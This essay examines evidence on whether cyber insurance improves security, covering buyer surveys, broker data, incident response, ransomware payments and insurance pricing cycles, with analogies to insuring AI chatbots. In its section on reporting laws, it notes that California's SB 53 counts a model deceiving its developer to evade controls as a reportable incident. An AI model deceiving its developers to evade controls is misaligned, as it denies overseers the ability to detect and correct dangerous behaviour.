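Researchers can adjust for differences between firms, such as size and sector, but only for those they can measure. A chief executive who is nervous about hackers may buy both insurance and better backups, and researchers have no data on that nervousness. Comparing the same firms before and after they buy insurance is better, but firms often buy it after a scare, when they would probably have spent more on security anyway.

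### What buyers say in surveys

*Cyber Insurance and Cyber Defenses 2024*, from Sophos, is the largest of the surveys. Sophos, which sells security products, paid the research firm Vanson Bourne to question 5,000 IT and security leaders in 14 countries, at organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees. Of the 4,498 with cyber insurance, 97% said they had invested in their defences to improve their insurance position. Of those that had invested, 76% said the spending got them cover they could not otherwise have had, and 67% said it got them a better price.

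Pain and Romanosky report the 76% as the share of surveyed companies that invested more in order to apply for insurance. In the original survey, about three-quarters of insured firms said they would not have qualified without the investment, which is a stronger claim if they were right. But the respondents may not have known. When Vanson Bourne asked what their policies covered, 40% thought ransom payments were included but weren't sure, so many of them were probably not closely involved in the negotiations with the insurer.

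The bigger problem is the lack of a comparison with uninsured firms. About 500 of the 5,000 respondents had no insurance, but the published question about investment went only to insured firms. If 90% of the uninsured firms had also improved their defences that year, the 97% figure would be weak evidence that insurance made firms more secure.

Delinea, which sells software for controlling logins and administrators' accounts, has run similar surveys. According to its *2023 State of Cyber Insurance Report* (2023), 96% of respondents bought at least one new security product before an insurer approved them, and 44% bought privileged access management, which Delinea sells. The next year's figure was 95%, but it counted only investment in identity security, according to Security Boulevard's *Delinea Survey Surfaces Spike in Cybersecurity Insurance Claims* (2024).

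The 2025 edition, Delinea's *Identity Security Controls Become Non-Negotiable for Coverage* (2025), draws on a survey of more than 750 security leaders by Delinea and the polling firm Censuswide. Delinea reports that insurers had required 51% of the organisations to adopt a product the insurer preferred. This is stronger evidence than the other figures that insurers changed what firms did, since few firms would have been planning to buy the exact product their insurer preferred. But a firm that swaps one vendor's product for another's may be no safer.

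Another 2025 result casts some doubt on Delinea's sample, in which 72% of organisations had made a cyber claim in the past year. If 72% of all policyholders claimed each year and the average claim cost $50,000, insurers would need $36,000 per policy just to pay claims, but an average primary policy brings in only about $2,300. Delinea's respondents probably work for larger firms that pay higher premiums, but either those firms were unusually unlucky or the respondents counted incidents that never led to a payment.

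In a survey of ten health systems, most had raised their security budgets, hired or promoted security staff, or adopted recommended controls to qualify for insurance. Premier's *Economics of Cyber Policies for Critical Care* summarises the study, which the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published. No security vendor was behind the survey, but its sample is so small that one different answer would change any percentage by ten points. The ten systems have 116 hospitals and are all members of Premier, a health care company that also employs the study's author.

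Discounts might matter more to big buyers than the earlier examples suggest. The hospital systems in the study paid premiums of between $75,000 and $3.2 million a year. A 25% discount on the largest premium would be $800,000, enough to employ several security specialists.

I expect some of the reported effect is real, because the surveys match insurers' accounts of turning applicants away. But all these figures measure spending or products, and a firm can buy a product without switching on the features that matter.

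### Refusals, success stories and interviews

Insurers also cite individual firms. Allianz refused to cover an airport that had no MFA for remote access and weak backups. Resilience describes a veterinary company that could get only limited cover because of its poor controls, and then built what Resilience considers a mature security programme. Both examples appear in Pain and Romanosky, where insurers' staff supplied much of the case material.

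The Resilience cases are presented as successes, so they can't be used to estimate how often such efforts fail. A refusal to insure also improves security only if the firm fixes the problem. If the airport found a less demanding insurer the following month, Allianz avoided a bad risk but the airport became no more secure.

Firms can more easily find a less demanding insurer in a soft market, when insurers compete for customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (2025) describes how early insurers made hands-on security assessments and how soft markets later led to light-touch questionnaires. The effect of insurance on security has therefore probably changed from year to year, and evidence from 2021, when cover was scarce, may overstate the effect in 2026.

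In a survey for the insurer QBE, 32.5% of respondents were unaware of any free risk management services in their policy. Some firms buy a policy only because a customer's contract requires one, so they have little reason to improve their security beyond the insurer's minimum.

Interviews are better for explaining how insurers might influence firms than for measuring how much they do. London underwriters told Woods that a firm's security controls could decide whether they offered it coverage. They knew their own decisions, but they could not see what their customers would have done without insurers, and they had an interest in believing that they made a difference.

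Shauhin Talesh is much more sceptical, and in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity* calls insurance companies "symbolic regulators". A firm can write a security policy, send its staff on a course and tick every box on the form without becoming harder to attack. Talesh has also suggested that insurers, who call themselves "quarterbacks" of the response to an attack, concentrate on limiting losses afterwards. To test either idea against the insurers' version, a researcher would need to check what was actually running on policyholders' networks before and after they bought cover.

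### Ning's study of a large US broker

Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen came closer to this than the surveys did. Ning's data came from one of the largest US insurance brokers and combined clients' insurance purchases from 2019 to 2022 with their past cyber incidents and with security scores from outside vendors.

Riskier firms were more likely to buy insurance, whether Ning measured risk by incidents or by scores. According to the abstract on Ning's *Working papers* page, riskier firms are also more likely to use a broker. The table of 2,000 firms shows the same pattern, so a simple comparison of insured and uninsured firms would probably make insurance look worse than it is.

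This pattern could arise because riskier firms want insurance more, or because insurers choose riskier firms and charge them more. Ning separated the two explanations using the broker's client questionnaires, which recorded how firms rated their own security, whether they intended to apply for insurance and whether they ended up insured. Only the answers for 2021 and 2022 were complete enough to use.

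Firms that intended to apply had often suffered an incident or seen their security score fall. A firm's own assessment of its security was a statistically significant predictor of whether it obtained cover, but its size and outside security score were not. Insurers thus seem to have relied on what applicants told them. According to the abstract, this kind of screening is only weakly correlated with the underlying risk.

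*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) models an applicant who can exaggerate its security to get a better deal but risks punishment if the insurer checks later. Suppose exaggerating saves a firm $5,000 a year, and the firm has a 2% chance each year of a $500,000 claim. If the insurer audits every claim and refuses to pay when it finds a false answer, lying costs the firm an average of $10,000 a year, more than it saves. If the insurer audits only a third of claims, the average cost falls to about $3,300, and the firm comes out ahead by lying.

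Outside scores had no meaningful effect on premiums either. Insurers mainly controlled their exposure by capping how much cover they sold, especially to large firms. Oddly, small firms with recent incidents got higher limits.

A coverage limit can still discourage carelessness. In the earlier example, $3,000 of offline backups cut the chance of a $500,000 loss from 3% to 2%, and a fully insured firm dropped them. With a $150,000 limit, the firm bears the other $350,000, so the backups save it $3,500 a year in expected losses and it keeps them without the insurer having to check. But the firm takes no more care than it would have taken uninsured, so the limit doesn't achieve the outcome hoped for at the 2012 workshop.

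The caps may also have little to do with individual firms. *The supply of cyber risk insurance* (Eling, Kartasheva and Ning, 2024) argues that extreme losses, uncertain odds and poor information make outside investors' money too expensive for cyber insurers. It uses a 2017 change in the US taxation of reinsurance bought from foreign affiliates to show that insurers rely mainly on capital from within their own groups. An insurer with limited capital would cap its large policies even if it knew every customer's risk exactly.

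### What Ning found on moral hazard and adverse selection

Ning found no evidence that firms became riskier after buying insurance, either in their security scores or in their likelihood of an incident. This is the best available evidence against serious moral hazard in cyber insurance, but it does not rule out a moderate amount.

- Incidents are rare. As in the earlier calculation about backups, telling a 2% yearly risk from a 3% one takes about 3,800 firms in each group, so a study can easily miss a real change.
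- Outside scores cover what a scanner can see. A firm that stops testing its backups keeps the same score and is no more likely to have an incident, but the next incident will cost it much more.
- Two effects may cancel out. If the insurer's requirements cut a firm's risk by a fifth and complacency adds it back, a before-and-after comparison shows nothing.

For the same reasons, Ning's result doesn't show that insurance made firms safer.

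The evidence for adverse selection is stronger. Riskier firms sought cover, and insurers didn't charge them more for a poor score. Ning also ran a difference-in-differences test, comparing how outcomes changed where a tax reform applied and where it did not, and the result supported adverse selection too.

The study covers one broker's clients in a few unusual years. Ning also warns against blaming insurers too quickly for ignoring the scores. Usually only large insurers had access to them, and finding out whether a new score is reliable takes time. Vendors also revise scores after incidents. A revised score looks like a good predictor in hindsight, but an underwriter in 2021 would not have had it.

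### Does insurance replace security spending?

*Ahead of the Breach* (Oyima-Antseleve, 2023), a draft paper, uses SecurityScorecard's ratings of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of listed US firms, from October 2022 to October 2023. It found that insured firms had weaker security and were more prone to attacks. Oyima-Antseleve concludes that insurance was replacing investment in defences.

The pattern fits adverse selection as well as it fits that conclusion. In the example of 2,000 firms, the insured ones look worse even though insurance cut everyone's risk. One of Oyima-Antseleve's own hypotheses is that more exposed firms are more likely to buy insurance. The ratings cover only thirteen months, which leaves little time to observe a firm's security before it bought its policy. I give Ning's result more weight here because Ning looked for a change in risk after firms became insured.

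For very large companies, insurance may not matter much. Oyima-Antseleve cites Target, whose 2013 breach cost $252 million before insurance and tax deductions. Insurers paid $90 million and tax deductions saved another $57 million, leaving Target with $105 million, roughly 0.1% of a year's sales. Even the full cost would have been less than 1% of revenue. If such a company spends too little on security, it is probably mainly because it can afford a breach.

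### How insurance could lower security in theory

Massacci, Swierzbinski and Williams (2017), in *Cyberinsurance and Public Policy*, show how insurance could reduce security even if insurers know everything about their customers. In their model, attackers have to pay to mount an attack, and they stay out if the expected reward is too small. When one firm strengthens its defences, attacks become a little less profitable and some attackers leave, which also benefits other firms. The firm ignores that benefit to others, so it spends less on security than would be best for everyone. Insurance removes the firm's fear of a large loss, which was one of its reasons to spend anything, so total security spending falls and more attackers enter.

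A monopoly insurer might even gain from this, as long as it knows the odds of a loss. It can charge a firm its expected loss plus whatever extra the firm would pay to avoid uncertainty. For example, a firm worth $1 million might face a possible loss of $500,000. Under a common formula for risk aversion (logarithmic utility), the firm would pay about $3,800 above its expected loss if the chance of the loss were 2%, and about $5,600 if it were 3%, so the insurer would earn more at the higher risk.

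This seems to conflict with Ben-Shahar and Logue's argument that insurers profit from every loss they prevent. Both can be right, because an insurer gains from fewer attacks while a policy is in force, but nobody would renew if attacks stopped altogether.

The monopoly result has little bearing on the US, where well over a hundred insurers sell cyber cover. In the model, total security spending also falls when insurers compete, which is more worrying. But the model isn't based on data, and the effect depends on how quickly attackers react when defences change. Pain and Romanosky describe a more encouraging 2017 model by Khalili and colleagues, in which insurers that can monitor their customers write contracts that reward firms for protecting each other, though no insurer sells such a contract yet.

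Insurance could also have opposite effects before and after an attack. *Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* analyses firms' efforts at each stage separately, and a closely related paper published by GARP, an association of risk managers, finds that insurance discourages prevention but encourages firms to limit the damage afterwards. The GARP paper compares this to full health insurance, which can discourage preventive care because somebody else pays for treatment. If so, insurance would look harmful in a study that counts only attacks but might look beneficial in one that counts only total losses.

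### What insurers' own results add

Trout and colleagues defend cyber insurers with evidence from loss ratios. Among the 20 largest US cyber insurance groups, the quarter with the lowest loss ratios did 29% better than the market on average over eight years. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such a large gap, and that careful selection of customers, required controls and advice on preventing losses must also contribute.

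Luck can explain much of the difference in loss ratios. Suppose 20 identical insurers each cover 1,000 of the firms from the first example, with a 2% chance of a $500,000 loss and a target loss ratio of 50%. In a typical year, the luckiest five would have a loss ratio of about 37%, or 27% below the market. The biggest insurance groups have far more than 1,000 customers, which reduces the role of luck, but their claims also vary much more in size, which increases it.

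If the same insurers do well every year, luck is unlikely to be the reason. Trout and colleagues name two such insurers, Beazley and Corvus (now part of Travelers), which combine insurance with extensive preventive services and report low loss ratios. But they could also be attracting safer customers, in which case they would have fewer claims than their rivals even if their advice were useless. To show that the services reduce claims, we would need to see claims fall among firms that received them, compared with similar firms that did not.

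### What would settle the question

| Evidence | What it supports | What would rule out the rival explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys of buyers | Many firms add controls around the time they apply | The same questions put to similar uninsured firms |
| Refusals and case studies | Some firms improve after an insurer demands it | Following every refused firm, including those that found another insurer |
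| Interviews | Underwriters use controls to decide whom to cover | Checks of what firms changed on their networks |
| Ning's broker data | Riskier firms buy more, and no rise in risk shows up afterwards | A larger sample, with data on internal controls and the size of losses |
| Ratings of listed companies | Insured firms are riskier | Ratings of the same firms for years before and after they bought |
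| Insurers' loss ratios | Some insurers do much better than others | Claims per firm for similar customers, with and without the insurer's services |
| Economic models | Insurance can lower security, or raise it if insurers monitor well | Measurements of how attackers and firms react |

### What an AI insurer could record from the start

Cyber insurers mostly didn't collect the data in the last column, and they can't collect it retroactively. AI insurers can still collect theirs, and performance tests make this easier. A tester needs about 23,500 conversations with each version of a chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in its rate of false refund promises from 0.2% to 0.1%.

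The insurer should run the first test before it tells the applicant what it requires. It should also ask which safeguards the firm already has and which it has budgeted for, so that it doesn't later take credit for changes the firm had already planned. It should keep the original scores unchanged to avoid the problem with revised security scores. Unannounced tests during the year would show whether the firm became less careful once it was insured.

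Insurers can use renewal dates to test, with little extra work, whether a requirement reduces losses. For example, an insurer might decide that from 1 July every new or renewed policy will require a manager to approve refunds above $200. Firms that renew in July must comply at once, while firms that renewed in June have another 11 months. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so if the July group has smaller losses by the following spring, the requirement is the likely reason. Some June firms may hear about the rule and comply early, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

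The insurer could also offer a free service, such as red teaming, to a randomly chosen half of its customers in the first year and to the rest in the second. US rules against unfairly discriminatory rates would make random discounts harder to arrange.

These experiments compare insured firms with each other, so they show whether a requirement or a service works but not whether having a policy makes a firm careless. To find that out, the insurer has to track firms it did not cover. The most useful are those that narrowly failed its pass mark, because they closely resemble the firms that narrowly passed. They have no reason to keep reporting their losses to an insurer that turned them down, so it would have to offer them something in return, perhaps a free test of their system each year.

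## What insurers do after an attack

Insurers clearly shape what happens after an attack, though it is hard to tell how much they improve security beforehand. Woods and Böhme, in *How Cyber Insurance Shapes Incident Response*, consider paying for incident response the most significant thing cyber insurers do. Incident response means finding out what the attackers did, shutting them out and getting the firm running again. Pain and Romanosky estimate that incident response, legal advice, public relations and letters to customers together make up about 52% of claims expenses.

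### From the first call to the last payment

Suppose the furniture maker's staff arrive at work to find the order system locked and a ransom note on the screen. The office manager calls the insurer's hotline. In the US, a law firm usually answers. The lawyer recommends a forensic firm to work out how the attackers got in and what they took. The forensic firm comes from the insurer's panel, a list of companies whose fees the insurer has agreed to pay.

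In *Lessons Lost*, Woods, Böhme and colleagues (2023) studied how these panels work by interviewing 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 incident response specialists and 16 people from the insurance business, and searching the websites of 24 insurers for their panels. Panel firms typically charge about 30% less than the market rate. The furniture maker can use a forensic firm it already knows, but it must name the firm when it buys the policy and may have to pay the difference in price. A few firms get much of the work, especially the legal work. In 2022 the law firm Mullen Coughlin was on 20 panels.

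The lawyer often hires the forensic firm on the victim's behalf, mainly to keep the firm's findings confidential. The lawyer and the firm have already agreed on prices and contract terms, so they only have to settle details such as how many machines to examine.

If the backups don't work, the furniture maker may negotiate with the gang. One forensic firm handled the investigation and regularly left negotiation to a second firm and payment to a third, partly because a victim that pays a gang under government sanctions may be breaking the law. *The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2025) examined 237 published negotiation transcripts. Victims got no discount in exchanges of ten messages or fewer, but 86% of exchanges with more than 100 messages produced one, and the median discount in that group was about two-thirds. Longer negotiation may not explain all of the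 difference, since a gang that is willing to bargain will also exchange more messages.

Paying the ransom doesn't always end the outage. Of the 119 Dutch and other European victims in the same paper who paid, three never received a key to unlock their files, eight received one that was late or only partly worked, and nine faced a further demand. Restoring from backups also has risks. Two victims restored theirs before cleaning their systems, and both were infected again within days.

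Finally, the furniture maker sends the insurer its invoices and an estimate of its lost income, and the insurer checks them against the policy. Panel firms know what documents the insurer wants, which speeds up payment.

Insurers rarely check the forensic work themselves. They rely on the lawyers and on spoken reports, and they give less work in future to a forensic firm that disappoints them. The firm therefore has more reason to please lawyers and insurers than to please the attacked company, which may never need it again. Woods and colleagues at first suggested that low fees were reducing the quality of the work. A participant in their online workshop replied that in a crisis it is a huge benefit to have companies that have already agreed contracts and are used to working together.

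### How much of the loss a policy pays

Cyber insurers seldom reject a claim outright. The broker Willis Towers Watson analysed 4,650 cyber claims from more than 90 countries and found that 92% of notifications fell within the policy's cover. By comparison, British insurers accept more than 90% of motor claims, around 70% of home claims and closer to half of legal insurance claims. Pain and Romanosky report these figures and also cite data from the US, Canada and the UK in which payouts averaged close to 70% of incident costs for small and medium-sized firms.

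The two cyber figures differ because the first counts claims and the second counts money. Suppose the attack costs the furniture maker $500,000, and its policy has a $40,000 deductible and covers lost income only after the first day.

| | Cost to the firm | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|
| Response and restoration | $180,000 | $180,000 |
| Lost income, eight days at $30,000 | $240,000 | $210,000 |
| Customers lost in the following months | $80,000 | $0 |
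| Deductible | | −$40,000 |
| Total | $500,000 | $350,000 |

This claim falls within cover, so it belongs in the 92%, but the insurer pays only 70% of the loss.

The share falls much further if the sample includes firms without insurance. If 40% of breached firms have a policy and insurers pay 70% of those firms' losses, insurance covers 28% of the whole group's losses, assuming insured and uninsured firms lose the same amount on average. Large companies' losses can also exceed their policy limits or be of a kind their policies don't cover. Target's insurers covered only 36% of the cost of its 2013 breach.

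The 92% figure may also be slightly too high, because a firm that knows an exclusion applies may never notify its insurer, and because Willis Towers Watson sells the policies it was assessing.

### Why insurers concentrate on the aftermath

Early cyber insurers did hands-on security assessments, but stopped because customers found them intrusive and the insurers couldn't show that the assessments improved their results. After an attack, however, customers want as much help as possible, and an insurer that buys response services in bulk can provide it at a fairly predictable cost.

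Insurers could have handled ransoms the way kidnap insurers do. Since the late 1970s, kidnap insurers at Lloyd's have employed professional negotiators who bargain slowly, so that most kidnappers earn little. Some of these insurers also covered cyber extortion until around 2019. But slow bargaining made little sense when ransoms were small. If the furniture maker loses $30,000 a day, it shouldn't spend an extra day getting a $25,000 demand down to $10,000. A public utility in Lansing, Michigan, paid a $25,000 ransom in 2016, and its total bill for response and recovery was $2.4 million. Bargaining could also take so long that the breach became public and customers sued.

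Paying the ransom quickly was often the cheapest choice for the victim and its insurer, but it rewarded the gangs that were best at extortion. Response firms shared information about which gangs kept their word, so gangs had a reason to supply decryption keys that worked. Gangs also began to study victims' finances and set their demands accordingly. Economists call this third-party moral hazard, because the insurance changes the behaviour of someone outside the contract.

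Insurers have since become somewhat stricter. In 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association advised insurers to explore alternatives to paying a ransom and to share information with the authorities. Some insurers now reimburse a ransom only if the victim has notified the police.

### Whether insurance raises ransoms

*Ransomware Economics*, by Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, studied attacks from 2019 to 2022 that companies had reported to the Dutch police or brought to an incident response company. Of the 75 victims with insurance, 44% paid a ransom, compared with 24% of the 307 without it. The average ransom paid was about €708,000 for insured victims and €133,000 for uninsured ones.

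Insured firms may differ from uninsured ones in other ways, so the researchers adjusted for revenue, backups, data theft and several other factors. They modelled the decision to pay separately from the amount. After these adjustments, insurance had no statistically significant effect on whether a victim paid, but among victims who did pay, those with insurance paid about 2.8 times as much. Fully recoverable backups had the largest effect on the decision, and only 11% of victims with such backups paid.

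The first result doesn't fully rule out that insurers encourage payment, because it was adjusted for whether victims used the incident response company. Among victims who appear only in the company's records, 52% paid, compared with 21% of those who appear only in the police records. If insurance leads a victim to such a company, and the company makes it easier to pay, this method attributes the payment to the company rather than to the insurance. But victims in the worst trouble are probably the most likely to call for help, and they might have paid anyway.

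*The Ransomware Pricing Paradox* reanalyses the same Dutch cases, so it doesn't independently confirm these results. It too found that insurance had no direct effect on whether victims paid, but attackers gave insured victims smaller discounts. Victims with an incident response company were more likely to negotiate, and those who negotiated were more likely to pay. Meurs and colleagues suggest that insurance has no direct effect because it reimburses some of the ransom but also covers lost income, so victims can afford to hold out for longer.

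*Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand* (Perdikakis, 2026) models this idea. A firm pays a ransom only if, after insurance, paying costs it no more than refusing. The highest ransom it will accept is therefore the harm from refusing, plus what the insurer pays towards a ransom, minus what the insurer pays if the firm refuses. Suppose refusing would cost the furniture maker $500,000.

| Policy | Pays towards a ransom | Pays if the firm refuses | Highest ransom the firm accepts |
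|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0 | $500,000 |
| Ransom cover only | $300,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Lost income cover only | $0 | $400,000 | $100,000 |
| Both | $300,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |

If the gang can read the policy, it knows how much it can demand. In the model, the insurer then chooses to fully cover the harm from refusing to pay, which pushes the ransom down to what the gang could earn from the stolen data. If the gang can't see the policy, it has to guess, and the insurer can't lower the demand by writing a better contract. Insurance can then raise ransom payments if firms are short of cash, because it lets them pay ransoms they couldn't otherwise afford.

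Some gangs search victims' networks for insurance policies, and security specialists advise firms to hide them. That advice makes sense if the policy has generous ransom cover, but a gang that finds a policy like the third one in the table has a reason to demand a smaller ransom. The model leaves out some important effects by assuming that insurance changes neither the chance of an attack nor the firm's security.

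Insurers also say that they pay for alternatives to a ransom. In a case that the insurer Resilience supplied to Pain and Romanosky, ransomware disrupted a medium-sized public organization. The organization's insurer arranged investigators and lawyers and helped pay for data recovery. The organization had a shorter outage and did not pay the ransom. Like Resilience's other examples, this is a hand-picked success.

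The researchers' proposals would keep that help while making ransoms less attractive. Meurs and colleagues suggest setting higher limits for lost income than for extortion, or making victims pay part of any ransom. Perdikakis favours a regulatory cap on ransom cover. AXA went further in 2021 and announced that it would stop writing new policies in France that reimburse ransoms. Ending ransom cover entirely could bankrupt firms that have no working backups and can't raise the money, so a cap or a shared payment seems better.

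### What investigators don't write down

A forensic report showing that a furniture maker ignored a security update for five months would help the company avoid another attack, but it would also help customers who are suing the company. In US lawsuits, each side can demand the other's relevant documents, but two rules protect some of them. Attorney-client privilege covers communications made to get legal advice, including those with experts the lawyer relies on. Work-product immunity covers material prepared because a lawsuit seems likely.

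Neither rule clearly covers an ordinary investigation of a cyberattack. Courts consider who hired the forensic firm, who supervised and paid it, and who saw its findings. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than 60 interviews, reports that many lawyers respond by telling investigators not to recommend improvements and restricting their contact with the client's staff. They also insist on forensic firms that don't know the client's network well, and increasingly ask for no final report. Woods and colleagues, including Schwarcz and Wolff, found that some lawyers also edit reports to obscure the cause of an attack.

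The lawyers are protecting their clients, because a damaging report could cost a client far more than failing to learn from the attack would. But suppose the furniture maker's IT contractor hears on a call that the attackers got in through an old VPN device and that three other devices have the same flaw. If the contractor leaves before fixing them, the furniture maker may have no record of the problem.

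Insurers also struggle to learn which security controls failed, because lawyers routinely refuse to give them written findings. The insurers themselves put the lawyers in charge when lawsuits over stolen data were among their biggest costs, and they kept the arrangement for ransomware attacks, which lead to lawsuits less often. Avoiding a lawsuit saves an insurer money on the current claim, while the benefit of learning about security comes later and goes partly to its competitors.

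Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting incident response work whether or not a lawyer directs it. In return, firms would have to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis after an attack. Investigators could then write frank advice, and regulators and claimants could still find out what went wrong.

### Investigating an AI failure

Suppose that in September a group of customers sues the shop from the earlier example over refunds its chatbot promised in May. An investigator would need:

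- the full conversations, including any documents the chatbot looked up
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the prompt as it stood on each day
- a record of the chatbot's actions and permissions
- the results of any tests, and who approved each change.

The investigator could rerun the May conversations under the old and new prompts, repeating each one many times because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the old prompt produces two false promises per 1,000 conversations and the new one produces ten, the edit probably caused the increase. But the test is impossible if nobody saved the old prompt, and unreliable if the supplier has withdrawn that version of the model. If the shop deletes conversations after 90 days, most of the evidence will be gone by September. An insurer could require the shop to keep them longer, though stored conversations contain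 personal details that hackers might steal.

A liability insurer may have even more reason to discourage a written report about an AI failure than about a cyberattack. A firm can blame a cyberattack on a criminal, but when a chatbot fails on its own, the cause is often a decision by the firm or its supplier, so explaining the failure comes close to saying who was at fault. Written evidence that the firm saw poor test results and launched the chatbot anyway could make a lawsuit much more expensive.

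Privilege generally protects what people tell their lawyers but not the underlying facts, so the customers could still demand the model's conversations and test results. They might not get an expert's explanation of them, which other firms using the same model would also need most. But an insurer will sometimes want a thorough report, because it needs evidence of the model supplier's mistake if it hopes to recover its money from that company.

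Reporting laws cover few such failures. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the largest AI models, trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

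The law exempts these reports from public records requests, so insurers will mostly have to rely on the anonymised summaries that the state must publish each year from 2027. A chatbot that promises false refunds falls far below the law's thresholds, so if the shop's insurer wants a written account of what went wrong, it will have to require one in the policy.

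## Ransomware losses and the swings in price and terms

The insurer in the first example charged a firm $20,000 to cover a 2% chance each year of losing $500,000. If ransomware doubles both the chance and the size of the loss, expected claims rise from $10,000 to $40,000. The insurer has already fixed the price for the year, so its loss ratio goes from 50% to 200%. To get back to 50% at the next renewal, it would have to charge $80,000.

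Few firms would pay four times as much for the same policy, so insurers also change the terms. If the insurer pays only half of any loss, expected claims fall to $20,000 and it can charge $40,000. If it also requires security controls that cut the chance of an attack from 4% to 3%, it can charge $30,000.

Insurers can impose such changes in a hard market, when cover is scarce. Some have lost money and stopped selling, and others sell less because their reinsurers have pulled back. Cyber insurers depend heavily on reinsurers. According to the NAIC, they passed them 50–65% of worldwide premiums in 2022, and the five largest reinsurers have about 62% of that business. Once higher prices restore profits, new insurers and investors arrive and compete by charging less and requiring less of buyers. The market then stays soft until losses rise again.

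Price increases take time to work, because most policies run for a year. If an insurer doubles its prices on 1 January and its customers renew evenly through the year, half of them are still paying the old price at the end of June. Its premium income for the year rises by only 50%.

### Losses and premiums from 2017 to 2025

The figures below cover only US-based insurers, so the premiums are lower than the earlier totals, which included foreign insurers. The average premium is total premiums divided by the number of policies.

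| Year | Premiums | Average per policy | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $1.89 billion | $730 | 32.4% |
| 2018 | $2.03 billion | $680 | – |
| 2019 | $2.26 billion | $680 | 44.6% |
| 2020 | $2.75 billion | $690 | 66.9% |
| 2021 | $4.83 billion | $1,290 | 65.5% |
| 2022 | $7.26 billion | $1,860 | 44.6% |
| 2023 | $7.25 billion | $1,660 | 41.6% |
| 2024 | $7.08 billion | $1,620 | 48.7% |
| 2025 | $7.46 billion | $1,280 | 53.0% |

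The premiums and policy counts come from the NAIC's yearly reports, and Leader's Edge (2026) gives AM Best's loss ratios for 2021 to 2023. There is no matching loss ratio for 2018, but *Ransoming the Insurance Industry* (Banham, 2023) cites a separate S&P series that averages 48% over 2018 and 2019. The average premium fell in 2025 mostly because the number of small endorsements rose 54%.

In 2020 the loss ratio rose by half while the average premium rose by only 0.38%. Actuarial Review's *Cyber Challenges* reports that the number of claims per 100 policies was also virtually unchanged, but the average claim grew 53%, from $48,709 to $74,354. That increase alone would have raised the loss ratio from 44.6% to 68%, very close to the actual figure. Ransomware accounted for three quarters of claims that year, according to research cited by Carrier Management (2022), and most of these claims were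 for recovery costs, not ransoms.

The market overall still roughly broke even. The broker Aon put the combined ratio (claims plus the insurer's expenses, divided by premiums) at 95.4% for all US cyber policies and 100.1% for standalone ones. But that left insurers nothing to set aside for a catastrophe, and some did much worse. According to the NAIC, AXA and AIG, the second and third largest, had loss ratios of 98.2% and 100.6%, which exclude most of their expenses.

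### How fast prices rose and fell

| Quarter | Change in cyber prices | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2020 | +11% | Survey of US brokers |
| Q1 2021 | +18% | Survey of US brokers |
| Q3 2021 | +96% | Marsh, US |
| Q4 2021 | +130% | Marsh, US |
| Q1 2024 | −6% | Marsh |
| Q4 2024 | −5% | Marsh, US |
| Q3 2025 | −6% | Marsh |

The two peak figures are from Insurance Journal's *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Keep Moderating, With Exception of Cyber* (2022). Insurance Journal's *Rates in Review* (2025) notes that Marsh's index skews towards large accounts, so the figures probably overstate what most firms experienced. This skew may also explain part of the rise from 18% to 96% within six months.

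A 130% increase raises the $20,000 premium to $46,000. The broker Howden found in 2025 that worldwide cyber prices had fallen 22% from their mid-2022 peak, and the same cut would lower the premium to about $36,000. Despite several years of falling prices, buyers may still pay far more than they did in 2019.

### When insurers tightened their terms

During the soft market before 2019, insurers sometimes did almost no underwriting. Eduard Alpin, chief actuary at the insurer Resilience, told Actuarial Review that underwriters were often "only given a company name and asked for a quote, no application".

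By 2021 insurers had cut the largest limit they would offer some industries from $10 million to $5 million, and raised the amount policyholders had to bear themselves. AIG introduced a sublimit of 50% for any attack involving a ransom demand. Some insurers made customers bear half of any ransomware loss, so a furniture maker with a $500,000 loss would have had to pay $250,000 itself. Large firms that bought cover in layers also paid more, because insurers in the upper layers, which claims reach less often, began charging almost as much as the insurer at the bottom. The number of US policies fell by 6.8% in 2021.

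Requirements for security controls became strict at about the same time, roughly two years after losses began to rise. In October 2021 the NAIC said underwriters were only starting to use tools that examine an applicant's network before deciding whether to offer coverage. An underwriting manager at AXA XL told Jacobs and Javed (2022) that the company was "re-underwriting our entire book" because of ransomware.

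These requirements would also have helped insurers in 2018, by preventing some of the later claims. Insurers could impose them in 2021 because customers had few alternatives. Jon Laux, then head of cyber analytics at Aon's reinsurance business, said that year that buyers found insurers' questions excessive and a waste of time, but that if insurers wanted to ask more of them, "now they can".

### Whether insurers should have seen the losses coming

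Schwarcz and Wolff treat the losses of 2020 and 2021 as evidence that cyber insurers could not predict the risk they were insuring. Trout blames the COVID-19 pandemic, arguing that anxious people were easier to deceive, criminals could imitate public health notices, and companies sent staff home before IT departments had secured their connections. Because almost nobody foresaw the lockdowns, Trout thinks insurers failed to price the risk of a pandemic rather than the risk of cyberattacks. Trout adds that loss ratios and premiums have since returned to their earlier levels, and takes this as a sign that insurers' overall pricing works.

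The pandemic alone doesn't explain the rise in losses, which began earlier. The loss ratio rose from 32.4% in 2017 to 44.6% in 2019, and Laux puts the turning point in 2019. Prices had fallen every quarter from late 2016 to late 2018, then began to rise slowly in 2019. Aon also reported that ransomware incidents rose by 621% between the last quarter of 2018 and the last quarter of 2020. If they grew at a steady rate, they had more than tripled by the end of March 2020, when US lockdowns had barely begun. But growth may have been less steady, and the pandemic could account for much of the later increase.

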